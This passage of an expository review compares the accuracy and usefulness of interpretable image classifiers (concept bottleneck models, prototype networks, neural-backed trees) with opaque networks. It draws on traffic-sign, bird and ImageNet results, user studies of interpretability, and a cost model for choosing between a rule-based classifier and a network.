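Carmakers have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Costa de Araujo and colleagues consider a driving assistant that hands control back to the driver when it detects a roadworks sign. The requirement "Roadwork signs shall be detected" is hard to make more specific for an ordinary network, since only labelled pictures define what counts as such a sign. Engineers can set minimum figures for how many roadworks signs the network finds and how often it is right when it reports one. If the network uses concepts, they can also set a minimum for recognising the white background, the red border, the triangle and the construction symbol.

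The concepts also help explain errors. The best concept model missed one roadworks sign in the whole test set and classified it as a yield sign. It had recognised the colour, border and shape correctly but not the construction symbol. An engineer would know from this to collect more pictures of that symbol. An ordinary network that made the same mistake would have output only the wrong sign.

The researchers measure how serious an error is by counting the concepts the model got wrong. The missed roadworks sign scores 1. A warning sign for ice that the model classified as "keep right" scores 7, and its picture was badly degraded.

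They also propose rules that could catch errors on the road. For example, every sign must have exactly one main colour, exactly one shape and at most one border colour. In one picture of a priority-road sign, the model detected neither a colour nor a shape but classified the sign as "no entry". Under these rules, the car could have rejected that classification.

But the rules would have missed the other two errors, because they catch only descriptions that fit no sign. The concepts that the model predicted for the roadworks sign are a valid description of a yield sign, and those for the icy-road sign are a valid description of "keep right". The roadworks error mattered most for this driving assistant, and the list of concepts made it more likely by having only one entry for triangles. A German yield sign points down and a roadworks sign points up, so with separate entries for the two directions,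 the model would have had to get two concepts wrong to confuse the signs.

On German roads, the stop sign is the only octagonal sign and the only one with the word STOP, so realistic pictures can't show whether a model has learned the shape or the word. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026), a study of shortcuts in networks, therefore uses 7,227 artificial pictures that combine shapes, colours and symbols at random on random backgrounds, such as a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign. A network that had learned to detect the word instead of the octagon would fail on many of these pictures.

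Costa de Araujo and colleagues assigned concepts to each kind of sign rather than to each picture, so in their data the label "octagon" applies to exactly the same pictures as "stop sign". The researchers acknowledge that correlated concepts are hard to separate and that the part of the model that recognises them is still a black box. They also expect the method to be harder to apply to pedestrians, who have no standard shape or colour.

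### Leakage

The traffic-sign researchers rounded the concept scores to yes or no because of leakage, even though unrounded scores usually give better accuracy. Leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information beyond what the concept's name suggests. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) explains that people can then no longer read the score as the probability that the concept is present.

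Suppose a bottleneck model sorts 500 stop signs and 500 jackets using the single concept "red", and all of the signs and 100 of the jackets are red. If the model's last step received only a correct yes or no for "red", it couldn't tell the red jackets from the signs. But during training the model might learn to give signs a score of 0.99, red jackets 0.80 and all other jackets 0.05. The concept looks accurate because every score is on the correct side of 0.5, but the last step can now classify every picture correctly by answering "stop sign" only when the score is above 0.9.

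The model's accuracy is perfect, but its explanation is false. It appears to identify stop signs by colour alone, which is impossible because some of the jackets are just as red. The true answer to "Is it red?" gives 0.61 bits of information about the class, as before, while the model's score for "red" gives the full one bit. The extra 0.39 bits are information that leaked into the score beyond whether the object is red.

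Leakage can also make a model's answer wrong when a user corrects a concept. If someone sees that the model has given a jacket a score of 0.80 for "red" and raises it to 1 because the jacket is certainly red, the model will change its answer from "jacket" to "stop sign". The ability to correct a concept and get a better answer is one of the main attractions of these models.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes two measures of the problem. One estimates how much extra information the learned concepts contain about the class, as in the example. The other estimates how much extra information each concept contains about the others, such as when a score for "octagon" also reveals whether the sign is red. Both work on concepts represented as yes-or-no values, probabilities or longer lists of numbers.

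Rounding would remove the leak in the example, because 0.99 and 0.80 both become "yes". Costa de Araujo and colleagues think their model may be less accurate partly because of rounding and partly because it needs further refinement. If so, part of the 1.72-point gap comes from preventing leakage, and a leaky version would have had a smaller gap only because it was less interpretable. Accuracy comparisons between concept models should therefore account for whether the scores were rounded or leakage was measured.

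Neither remedy helps with the octagon, because leakage is information beyond the true concept, and in the German data the true concept "octagon" is already enough to identify a stop sign. The bird data have a similar problem. Because people's notes on individual birds were unreliable, researchers gave every bird of a species the features that most pictures of that species had. A bird whose wings are hidden may therefore be labelled "black wings", and a network can learn to predict that label only by recognising the species some other way.

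### Comparison with stored parts

ProtoPNet introduced the kind of part-matching network that Rudin recommends for pictures. According to *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), it works as follows:

1. An ordinary network converts the picture into a grid of seven by seven cells, each with a list of numbers.
2. The model compares every cell with its stored prototypes. Each prototype is a list of numbers that stands for a typical part, such as a bird's throat.
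3. For each prototype, it produces a map of how similar each cell is, which the user can view as a heat map over the picture.
4. A last layer weighs the similarities and adds them up to give a score for each class.

In a classifier that tells stop signs from jackets, one prototype might represent white letters on red and another a zip. A user could see that the model classified an image as a stop sign because one area resembled the lettering on a sign from the training set, but not why the network computed a high similarity between the two areas.

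*Tell me why* (2025) compares prototype models on CUB, a set of bird images, and on images of 196 car models. ProtoPNet scores 79.2% on the birds and 86.1% on the cars. ST-ProtoPNet, a later version with four times as many prototypes, scores 86.1% and 92.7%. An opaque alternative, the large vision model DINOv2 with a simple classifier on top, scores 89.6% and 88.2%. ST-ProtoPNet therefore scores 3.5 points lower than the opaque model on birds and 4.5 points higher on cars.

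The comparison is uneven because the models use different underlying networks. The older prototype models were also trained by adjusting the whole network to the birds or cars, whereas the DINOv2 figures come from training only the last step. An opaque model trained the same way might well have beaten the prototype models on cars too. *Tell me why* reports that its own prototype model, built on a large pre-trained network, also beats the simple DINOv2 classifier on cars.

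A list of prototypes can also give fewer reasons than it seems to. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) found that the original ProtoPNet often compares mostly the same part of the object. If all ten prototypes for a species show its head, the ten matches give the user only one reason for the classification. The paper's new method spreads the prototypes over more parts, and it was more accurate than earlier methods by 0.16 points on one large pre-trained network and by 2.39 points on another.

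### Decision trees on top of a network

The smallest accuracy gaps before 2025 came from models that changed only the last layer of a network. In an ordinary network, that layer has a list of weights for each class and chooses the class whose weights best match the picture. *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) replaced this single choice with a tree of smaller choices, called a neural-backed decision tree.

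They build the tree by repeatedly pairing the classes, or groups of classes, with the most similar weights. A group's weights are the average of those of its classes. At each branch, the model compares the picture with the weights of the groups below and gives each group a probability. The probability of a class is the product along its path:

p(class) = p(first branch) × p(second branch) × …

Suppose a tree first separates signs from clothing, and the model gives a picture of a faded stop sign a 45% chance of being a sign. Among signs, it gives "stop sign" a 95% chance, but among clothes it splits evenly between "jacket" and "shirt". A traditional tree would take the clothing branch and never go back. The neural-backed tree calculates 0.45 × 0.95, or about 43%, for "stop sign" and 0.55 × 0.5, or about 28%, for "jacket", so it answers correctly. However, its explanation is slightly stranger,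 because the chosen path starts with the branch that the model rated less likely.

On CIFAR-10, the tree reached 97.55% accuracy and the original network 97.62%. On ImageNet, the tree reached 76.60% and the network 77.23%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small pictures, the tree was more accurate, at 82.97% compared with the network's 82.09%.

That win doesn't show that the tree structure itself is more accurate. Wan and colleagues retrained the networks with an extra goal that rewards correct choices at every branch, and this also made the original networks up to two points more accurate with their ordinary last layer. It would be fairer to compare the tree with the retrained network, which may have matched or beaten it.

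The tree is also readable only if the groups have meanings. To name a group, the researchers use WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning, to find the closest category that includes all of the group's classes. A group of dogs and cats becomes "mammal". But the network groups classes by what their pictures have in common. Wan and colleagues note that birds resemble planes more than they resemble cats, because birds and planes both appear in the sky. The only natural name for a group of birds and planes is their shared background, which is useful to know because the network may be using it as a shortcut.

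With only two classes, this method could match the network's 99.0% accuracy but would not make the decision any easier to understand. The tree would have a single split, between "stop sign" and "jacket", and the network below it would do all the classifying.

### Concepts from large pre-trained models

Much of the work since 2025 takes a large vision model that someone else trained and looks for concepts in its representation, the list of numbers it computes for each picture. Shen, Qi and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability can Boost its Interpretability* that more accurate models of this kind also have more interpretable representations. This seems to contradict the idea of a trade-off, so it matters how they measured interpretability.

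They began with a library of concepts. In one version, the language model GPT-3 listed typical features of each class, which gave 370 concepts for the birds and 4,751 for ImageNet. In others, the concepts were patches of pictures or groups of similar patches. The researchers calculated a score for each concept from the representation, set the weakest scores to zero, and trained a simple linear classifier on the rest. They then compared its accuracy with that of a linear classifier on the full representation:

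retention(s) = accuracy from concept scores, with a share s set to zero ÷ accuracy from the full representation

Their interpretability score is the area under this curve as s goes from 0 to 1. A model scores well if a classifier that uses only its concept scores stays accurate even with few of them.

On ImageNet, the large vision transformer ViT-L was 87.99% accurate with its full representation and 86.85% accurate with concept scores, so it retained 98.70% of its accuracy. The smaller ViT-B retained 97.42%, falling from 80.58% to 78.50%. The same pattern appeared in other model families, on four image datasets and with every type of concept library, although it was less regular between families. On the bird dataset, ViT-L was 83.50% accurate with concept scores, compared with 75.90% for an early concept bottleneck model and 80.80% for ProtoPNet.

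These results show that adding a concept layer to a strong model can result in little loss of accuracy, and that this loss has shrunk as models have improved. They are weaker evidence about whether people can understand the models, because the tests didn't require anyone to understand them. Shen and colleagues point out that the measure also gives high values early in training, when both accuracies are equally poor.

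Leakage is a further concern because ViT-L represents a picture with 1,024 numbers, far fewer than the 4,751 concepts in the ImageNet library. When few scores are set to zero, the concept scores can therefore contain all the information in those numbers, as could the results of 4,751 random calculations with invented names. Leakage can't explain the whole correlation, which also appeared with libraries of only 200 visual concepts, but it means that high retention alone doesn't show that the names fit.

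The explanations are also not always short or informative. The 83.50% accuracy on birds required 247 concepts, while 123 concepts gave 81.30%. In one of the researchers' examples, the most important concept for recognising a dowitcher, a wading bird, is "a sandpiper". Dowitchers belong to the sandpiper family, so this explanation comes close to restating the answer.

Shen and colleagues also tried to improve accuracy by training models to make good predictions from few concepts. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 75.66% to 77.36%, and three newer models gained 0.2 to 0.5 points. But in a related test, ResNet-50 reached 76.62% when the researchers added the second classifier without setting any scores to zero, and 77.07% when they set a tenth of the scores to zero. About two thirds of the improvement in that test therefore did not depend on using fewer concepts.

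A model's accuracy is easier to interpret when the model may use only a few concepts. With a limit of about five concepts per decision, *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 71.08% on four collections, 2.48 points more than the best earlier model of this kind. It describes its results in several other tests as competitive with those of CLIP, the opaque model it builds on. The 71.08% can't be compared with ViT-L's 86.85% because the collections and the number of concepts differ.

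### The gaps side by side

The table compares the accuracy of each interpretable model with that of an opaque one on the same data. A negative gap means the interpretable model was more accurate. The years refer to the studies that reported the figures.

| Interpretable model | Dataset | Year | Its accuracy | Opaque model | Its accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outfit grader on edges and colours (Tangseng and Okatani) | Polyvore409k outfits | 2019 | 76.36% | Same design on colour photographs | 79.19% | 2.83 |
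| Neural-backed tree (Wan and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 2020 | 97.55% | WideResNet | 97.62% | 0.07 |
| Neural-backed tree | CIFAR-100 | 2020 | 82.97% | WideResNet | 82.09% | −0.88 |
| Neural-backed tree | ImageNet | 2020 | 76.60% | EfficientNet | 77.23% | 0.63 |
| Information pursuit (Chattopadhyay and colleagues) | Fashion-MNIST | 2022 | 85.60% | Best published network | 96.70% | 11.10 |
| Information pursuit | CUB birds | 2022 | 76.73% | Best published network | 82.70% | 5.97 |
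| Decision tree on average colour (Rizzo and colleagues) | Banana crates | 2023 | 97.16% | Vision transformer | 99.67% | 2.51 |
| Concept bottleneck (Costa de Araujo and colleagues) | German traffic signs | 2024 | 97.34% | Same network without concepts | 99.06% | 1.72 |
| ProtoPNet (*Tell me why*) | CUB birds | 2025 | 79.2% | DINOv2, linear classifier | 89.6% | 10.4 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | CUB birds | 2025 | 86.1% | DINOv2, linear classifier | 89.6% | 3.5 |
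| ST-ProtoPNet | Stanford Cars | 2025 | 92.7% | DINOv2, linear classifier | 88.2% | −4.5 |
| Concept scores from ViT-L (Shen and colleagues) | ImageNet | 2025 | 86.85% | Same ViT-L | 87.99% | 1.14 |

In the information pursuit rows, the opaque networks labeled "best published" were the best as of 2022, and later networks do better on the birds. The most informative rows are those where both models use the same underlying network, as with the traffic signs, the outfits and ViT-L. Their gaps are between one and three points. The larger gaps all come from comparisons with a different network, so they reflect other differences between the models as well as the accuracy lost to interpretability.

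However, the interpretable model in every row except the one for bananas still contains a network that nobody can follow. The banana tree is as readable as the rule model, but its task was unusually easy, with steady lighting and classes that differ mainly in colour. The small gaps for traffic signs and ImageNet therefore don't show that a short list of rules could come within two points of a network on such pictures.

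A small drop in accuracy can also mean a large relative increase in errors. The concept model for traffic signs was only 1.72 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network but made almost three times as many errors. On ImageNet, using concept scores lowered ViT-L's accuracy by 1.14 points but raised its errors by less than a tenth, because it was already wrong on 12% of the pictures.

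## Whether people do better with an interpretable model

The accuracy figures for signs, birds and bananas describe programs working alone. Fazelpour points out that a less accurate but more interpretable model could still lead to better decisions, but this depends on its users catching enough of its mistakes. The rule model makes 50 errors on the 1,000 test pictures. Its users would have to correct 40 of them, without overruling any right answers, to match the network working alone.

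### What a person could gain in theory

*Why Interpretability in Machine Learning?* (Varshney, Khanduri and colleagues, 2018) gives a mathematical argument that people should do better with an interpretable model. It treats the program and its user as two sensors in a row. The program examines a case and sends the user a message, which the user combines with separate information about the case to make the final decision. An opaque model can send only two messages, one for each class, while an interpretable model can send three or more, because a rule or a branch of a tree also shows the user what kind of case it is.

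Suppose a program labels 90% of pictures correctly, and a user who gets only a brief glimpse of each object is right 80% of the time. (These figures are invented.) If the program sends only "stop sign" or "jacket", the user should always accept its answer, and the pair will be right 90% of the time. Now suppose the program also reports whether it is sure:

| Message | Share of stop signs that get it | Share of jackets that get it |
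|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, sure | 80% | 2% |
| Stop sign, unsure | 10% | 8% |
| Jacket, unsure | 8% | 10% |
| Jacket, sure | 2% | 80% |

The program is still right 90% of the time. But when it is unsure, its answer is barely better than chance, so the user should go by the glimpse instead. Out of 100 pictures, the user and program together get 80 right when the program is sure, plus 80% of the 18 it is unsure about, for a total of 94.4.

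To make this general, Varshney and colleagues measure how well a set of messages separates the two classes by its Chernoff information:

C = −log min Σ pⱼ^(1−λ) qⱼ^λ, over all λ between 0 and 1

Here pⱼ and qⱼ are the probabilities of message j for a stop sign and for a jacket. If each message were equally likely for both classes, C would be zero. It is 0.51 for the two messages in the example and 0.84 for the four. Splitting a message into finer ones raises C whenever the finer messages favour one class to different degrees, and a higher C means the lowest achievable error rate falls faster as independent evidence accumulates. For a single picture, finer messages can't make an ideal user less accurate, but they don't always help. A user whose glimpse was right only 55% of the time should still accept every answer, so knowing which answers were uncertain wouldn't help.

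The result assumes that an interpretable model gives the user more information than an opaque one, and that the user combines this information perfectly with their own. The first assumption is doubtful because a neural network's score can also show the user when an answer is uncertain. Varshney and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't distinguish such a score from real interpretability. The theorem is therefore a better argument for giving users extra information with each answer than for choosing a model they can read.

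They also assume that the program and the user make unrelated errors on pictures of the same class. A faded sign in fog might fool both, though they conjecture that their conclusion would still hold in such cases. Because they compare equally accurate models, the proof doesn't show how much accuracy to give up for interpretability. Only experiments can show whether people come close to the ideal user.

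### Predicting the model's output

One might expect people who can read a model to be able to tell what it will do. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this, among other things, in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of each apartment's features. One version used only the floor area and the number of bathrooms, and the other used eight features. Some people saw the numbers inside the model, and others saw only its predictions. The two versions made the same rounded predictions for nearly every apartment, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

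In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then evaluated twelve new ones. A control group had no model. Everyone else guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see how the two-feature model worked guessed its predictions much more accurately than the other groups did (t = 12.1, where a value above about 2 is unlikely to arise by chance).

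People who could see inside the eight-feature model were the worst at guessing its predictions, even compared with those who saw no numbers. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but the same pattern appeared in a second experiment with 750 new participants. Eight multiplications and a sum are a lot to do in one's head, and the numbers may have distracted people from the simpler method of remembering what the model had predicted for similar apartments. Lipton's warning that a model's size matters more than its type therefore applies even to a model with eight inputs.

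In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues found no general advantage for interpretable models. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. The education workers used models that predict whether a Portuguese school student will fail, and the real estate workers used models that predict whether an American house will sell for at least $645,000. Each participant saw one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear model, and one opaque model, a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Some of the opaque models came with a SHAP chart showing how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

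For each model, participants predicted one output and named the feature that mattered most overall. Neither task showed a significant difference between interpretable and opaque models. In both fields, participants predicted outputs best with an opaque model, shown with the chart in housing and without it in education. They were worst at naming the most important feature when they used a decision tree. They often chose the feature at the top of the tree, whether or not it mattered most.

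However, these opaque models were less opaque than most because every participant also received a summary of each feature's importance. Each person answered only one question of each type per model, giving about 160 answers for each kind of model in each field, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points. Bell and colleagues also admit that some participants misunderstood the second task and looked for the feature that mattered most in the single case on the screen.

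They suggest that opaque models may often be both the most accurate and the easiest to understand. Their accuracy figures give this limited support. The best opaque and interpretable models differed by only about one percentage point in overall accuracy. Since tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, the researchers also measured how often the models were right about their highest-ranked quarter. The best opaque model scored 85% on this measure and the best interpretable one 78%. But the random forest that participants used also scored 78%, so the study did not test how well people understood the more accurate model.

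People can also learn to predict an opaque image classifier's answers from examples. *I-CEE* (Rong, Qian and colleagues, 2023) chooses the examples to suit each user. The program has the user label some pictures and uses those labels to estimate which visual concepts that person relies on. It then looks for training pictures where the user is likely to be confident but wrong about the network's answer, and shows them with the correct prediction and a heat map. Someone who sorts signs by colour might see several red signs that the network distinguishes by shape.

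Rong and colleagues tested the method on German road signs with a simulated user, a program that could tell apart only two of four similar classes. They also ran experiments with 100 people, who predicted the network's answers significantly better with tailored examples than with examples chosen by an earlier method called Bayesian Teaching. The human results are better evidence that the method works, because the simulation shows only that it can correct gaps the researchers built into the simulated user. But both methods explain an opaque network, so the experiments don't show whether people would predict an interpretable model's answers even better.

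### Correcting its mistakes

Knowing what a model will do is mostly useful if it helps people decide when to ignore it. In the apartment experiments, participants would have done best to follow the model on ordinary apartments, because it was more accurate than they were. But their estimates differed from the model's predictions by about as much with a readable two-feature model as with a hidden eight-feature one (t = 0.67). The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. Participants who had a model estimated prices better than the control group but worse than the model alone.

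The last two apartments were unusual. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both versions of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so their predictions were far too high. The cause of the error was on the screen for anyone who could see the model's numbers.

On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the numbers corrected the model less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). The same happened in the second experiment, where the researchers divided the prices by ten in case New York prices had confused people (p < 0.001). On the less extreme apartment, the amount of correction didn't differ significantly between readable and hidden models in either experiment. The control group estimated its price better than people who had a model, probably because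 the high prediction had pulled the others' estimates upward.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people paid so much attention to the numbers that they missed the odd combination of rooms. Two further experiments support this. In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated all twelve prices before they saw any model, and those given a readable model then corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a text pointing out that an apartment was unusual. Readable models again led to smaller corrections among participants who didn't see the text, but the difference essentially disappeared among those who did.

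With the warning, showing the numbers no longer did harm, but it didn't help either. A warning would also be easy to add to an opaque model. If someone had to check the rule model's answers, a note such as "this red object has an unusual outline" might therefore prevent more mistakes than the rules themselves. But two odd apartments are a narrow basis for a general claim about errors, and a price formula has no picture that a user can check.

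Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, cite two studies in which heat maps failed to improve people's classification of images, and it made no apparent difference whether the maps highlighted highly relevant areas or completely irrelevant ones. Müller and colleagues point out that classifying a fully visible picture may be a poor test, since a person who can see the whole object hardly needs a heat map.

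They therefore showed people only the highlighted parts of each picture. One popular method, Grad-CAM, selected parts that people could easily recognise in landscapes and indoor scenes but not in pictures of objects. Another, XRAI, had the opposite pattern. XRAI's maps would probably be better for stop signs and jackets, but people's success in recognising the fragments is only indirect evidence that they could use the maps to catch a network's errors.

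### Finding a hidden fault

*Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could discover that a classifier relies on the wrong feature, which is a different skill from correcting a single answer. The study used pictures of two invented animals made of blocks. A Peeky has its legs turned inwards, and a Stretchy has them turned outwards. When the legs were in between, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour also helped the network tell them apart.

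Because a program generated the pictures, the researchers could change one feature at a time and measure its effect. Changing the legs reversed the network's answer 41.7% of the time, changing the animal's colour 7.1%, and changing the shape of its blocks 3.9%. Changing the background reversed 2.6% of answers, but in no consistent direction, so the researchers counted it as irrelevant, along with the animal's posture.

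They assigned 240 people with academic degrees to three groups. The first saw 50 pictures sorted by how strongly the network's output favoured each animal, with no further explanation. The second saw counterfactuals, in which a program gradually altered each picture to change the network's answer. The third saw sets of pictures with highlighted regions that represented concepts found inside the network. Everyone then judged whether each of the five features was relevant to the network's answers. After the researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the task, 192 remained. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

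| What people saw | People | All features | Legs | Colour | Background | Block shape | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted pictures | 71 | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 95.8 | 93.0 | 70.4 |
| Counterfactuals | 62 | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 79.0 | 90.3 | 71.0 |
| Concepts | 59 | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 | 32.2 |

Overall, people did not do significantly better with counterfactuals than by looking at sorted pictures (effect size r = 0.09). They did much worse with concepts (r = 0.78), scoring below chance. An animal's colour, shape and posture all occupy the same part of the picture, so highlighting that part doesn't show which of them matters. Some participants also expected a relevant region to be highlighted in every picture.

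The counterfactuals helped people find the network's use of colour, a shortcut an engineer would want to know about. But they also led more people to think the background mattered, because the alterations changed it very slightly. Twenty-one people noticed the change, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant. Some participants missed the role of colour because they assumed that if it mattered, every blue animal would have to be a Peeky, when the network had learned only a tendency.

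All three groups studied the same opaque network, so the experiment did not directly test readable rules. The results do weaken one argument for such rules, since people worked out most of what the network relied on from its answers alone. But people can read whether the rule model uses colour, without having to infer it from 50 pictures. The invented animals also had only five features to consider, all listed in the questionnaire. An engineer looking for an unknown shortcut has no such list, and might never think to check for rulers or file compression.

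Müller and colleagues describe another study in which heat maps helped people detect a network's biases and work out its strategy, but did not help them understand why it failed on particular pictures. People who find a fault may also still approve the model. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, participants tended to judge a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

### Liking an explanation

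People's opinions of a model are easier to collect than evidence of what they can do with it. In the first apartment experiment, participants reported slightly more confidence in the readable two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. This effect was small (d = 0.23, or about a quarter of a standard deviation) and shrank to an insignificant 0.07 in the second experiment. Participants in the first experiment followed both models equally closely. Bell and colleagues' participants found the interpretable models more confusing than the opaque ones. The banana graders who preferred a colour chart to a heat map leaned the opposite way, but neither result shows who made better decisions.

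Two studies of railway safety show how such opinions can mislead. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) had 33 people rate a simulated AI system that judged from a picture whether someone near railway tracks was in danger. The system explained each judgement by displaying five other pictures that it supposedly treated as similar to the original. If the original showed someone walking on the tracks, the five might all show the same thing, or they might show people doing various things on the tracks. Varied pictures suggest that the system has learned to recognise the general danger of being on the tracks, so Müller expected people who saw them to rate the system just as highly.

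On a scale from 0 to 100, exact matches averaged 62.8 and sensible generalisations 54.8. Explanations that consistently showed the wrong action, such as standing instead of walking, averaged 56.6, not significantly different from the average for sensible generalisations. People were more sensitive to what mattered most. The average fell to 39.9 when the explanation varied the person's position relative to the tracks, and to 31.9 when it matched only in something like clothing.

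People's ratings depended at least as much on whether they agreed with the system's answer as on the quality of its explanation. When the system judged a scene dangerous, people rated an exact explanation 90.8 if they agreed and 40.7 if they disagreed. The 40.7 is lower than the 44.3 they gave an irrelevant explanation for an answer they agreed with. A classifier that is right for a bad reason could therefore get a better rating than one that makes a mistake and explains it well.

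Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, studied how people react to a possible shortcut. They showed 59 people similar explanations and varied whether four features stayed the same across the five pictures. If all five had the same background as the original, that suggested the system was using the background to judge danger. An instruction video had warned participants that overly similar explanations might mean the system would fail on other pictures.

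| Feature | Rating when it stayed the same | Rating when it varied | Effect size (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 | 0.465 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 | 0.405 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 0.466 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 0.046 |

Partial η² is the share of the variation in ratings that a feature accounts for once the other factors are set aside. Participants wanted the explanation to preserve all three relevant features, but on average they didn't mind whether it preserved the background. Forty of the 59 rated constant and varied backgrounds within five points of each other. Fourteen preferred a constant background, and only five preferred the varied background that an engineer worried about shortcuts should want.

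When the distance from the tracks varied, participants gave higher ratings to explanations with a constant background. They therefore favoured a system that seemed to recognise the place but ignore how close a person was to the tracks. Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have rated whether a feature matters for danger, which is an easier question than whether the system was using it. If so, a user shown five stop signs against a blue sky would approve of the signs and ignore the sky.

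The participants in both studies were not railway experts, the AI was simulated, and nobody had to decide whether to put it into service. People with more at stake might look more carefully. But real shortcuts, such as those that arise when all the pictures come from the countryside or from sunny days, are harder to see than a background that repeats exactly.

### Which users the evidence covers

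Most participants were lay people who spent between a few minutes and a couple of hours with an unfamiliar model. The evidence supports only the claim that they find a very small readable model easier to predict. It doesn't support the claim that they correct such a model more often, and in the apartment experiments they sometimes corrected it less. Counterfactuals helped lay users find one specific fault in an opaque network, but not faults in general. Bell and colleagues' participants worked in the relevant fields but spent only about ten minutes on the survey, which is too short to learn where a model tends to go wrong.

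None of these experiments tested engineers who had weeks to study a classifier and the authority to change it. The best evidence about such engineers in this debate is Rudin's account of the New York manhole project, in which power engineers read the models and pointed out faults in the data. It is a single case with no comparison group, so it can't show that the engineers would have missed those faults with an opaque model. But the engineers had the time and knowledge that participants in the apartment experiment lacked, and they were looking for general faults rather than checking answers one at a time.

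When a classifier tells stop signs from jackets, an engineer is the person most likely to benefit from being able to read its rules, because an engineer has time to look for faults in them before anyone installs the program in a car. A driver has no time to consult three rules before the car brakes. A shop assistant checking catalogue photographs can already see that a picture shows a red jacket, and learns nothing more about the jacket from the rule that mislabelled it.

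## When the less accurate model is the better choice

An engineer can look for faults in the rule model, but it makes 40 more errors in every 1,000 pictures. Whether it is the better choice depends on what people do with the rules after reading them and how serious the extra errors are.

### What people want interpretability for

Suppose the stop signs in one town have faded to pink. An engineer who reads the rule model's first rule can foresee the problem before the program goes into use and fix it by widening the definition of red. To fix the network, the engineer would have to photograph faded signs and retrain it, which might change its answers to other pictures. Fazelpour cites research on how an update can make a model more accurate overall but less accurate in the cases where users had good reason to rely on it.

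Readable rules can also help people who never work on the program. Someone harmed by a decision can contest it more easily if they know the grounds for it, and they can also find out who is responsible. If the second rule lets a region's width and height differ by a tenth, somebody chose that figure and can be asked to defend it. Nobody can trace the network's mistakes to a single choice like that, though people did choose its training pictures and approve its release. Fazelpour recommends the concept of "agency laundering" to researchers who study how organisations conceal their responsibility for such choices.

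Fazelpour also lists trust, safety and public accountability among the aims interpretability is supposed to serve, but it doesn't always serve them. He cites a study in which people lost trust in an algorithm's predictions when they saw that a simple decision tree had produced them. Other methods may also work better. If the aim is safety, testing the network on pictures from many towns might prevent more accidents than replacing it with rules, and it would leave the network's accuracy intact. A buyer should therefore ask what faults someone reading the rules would catch and how much harm those faults would do.

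### Putting a price on a hidden fault

Let p be the chance that a program has a serious fault its test didn't reveal, and L the loss this fault would cause in use. Let d be the added chance that engineers find the fault in time because they can read the program. If they would find it 80% of the time in the rule model and 30% of the time in the network, d is 0.5. The expected loss from the fault is then 0.2 × p × L with the rule model and 0.7 × p × L with the network, a difference of p × d × L.

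On the other side, the rule model is wrong on an additional 4% of pictures. If N is the number of decisions and c the cost of an ordinary error, those errors cost 0.04 × N × c. The rule model is therefore the better choice when

p × d × L > 0.04 × N × c

This inequality gives both programs the same chance of a fault, although three rules have fewer places where one could occur than a network does. It leaves out the work of fixing a fault once someone has found it. It also counts missed signs and false alarms equally, which makes the network look better than it is when missed signs do most of the harm.

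Fazelpour's point about whole processes implies that if people check the program's answers, the 0.04 should be replaced by the difference in the errors that remain after they finish. If reading the rules helped them catch enough mistakes, that difference would be zero or negative, and there would be no loss of accuracy to justify.

### Three uses

In the next three cases, N is 100,000, p is 0.1 and d is 0.5. These values and all the prices are invented, and each program is as accurate as it was in the test.

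The first example is an app that searches its users' own photographs. A wrong result wastes a moment of the user's time, worth one cent, and a hidden fault costs the company $100 in complaints.

Suppose a highway agency is making an inventory of its stop signs. A survey van drives each road several times, and staff recheck any place where the classifier's answers differ between trips. Rechecking costs about $1 per error and catches most ordinary errors, since a pedestrian in a red jacket won't be there on the next trip. But it misses any fault that produces the same wrong answer on every trip, and the agency would then have to repeat the survey for $200,000.

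The third case is automatic braking. Ordinary errors cost $500 each on average, because most cause at worst a needless or late stop. A hidden fault leads to accidents and a recall, which together cost $10 million.

| Use | Cost of an error (c) | Loss from a hidden fault (L) | Value of reading the rules (p × d × L) | Cost of the additional errors (0.04 × N × c) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
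| Photo search | $0.01 | $100 | $5 | $40 | Network |
| Road-sign inventory | $1 | $200,000 | $10,000 | $4,000 | Rule model |
| Automatic braking | $500 | $10 million | $500,000 | $2 million | Network |

The rule model is the better choice for the inventory but not for the car, even though people often say that interpretability matters most when the stakes are high. A hidden fault does 50 times as much harm in the car as in the inventory, while an ordinary error does 500 times as much. High stakes raise both sides of the inequality, so they don't settle which program is better.

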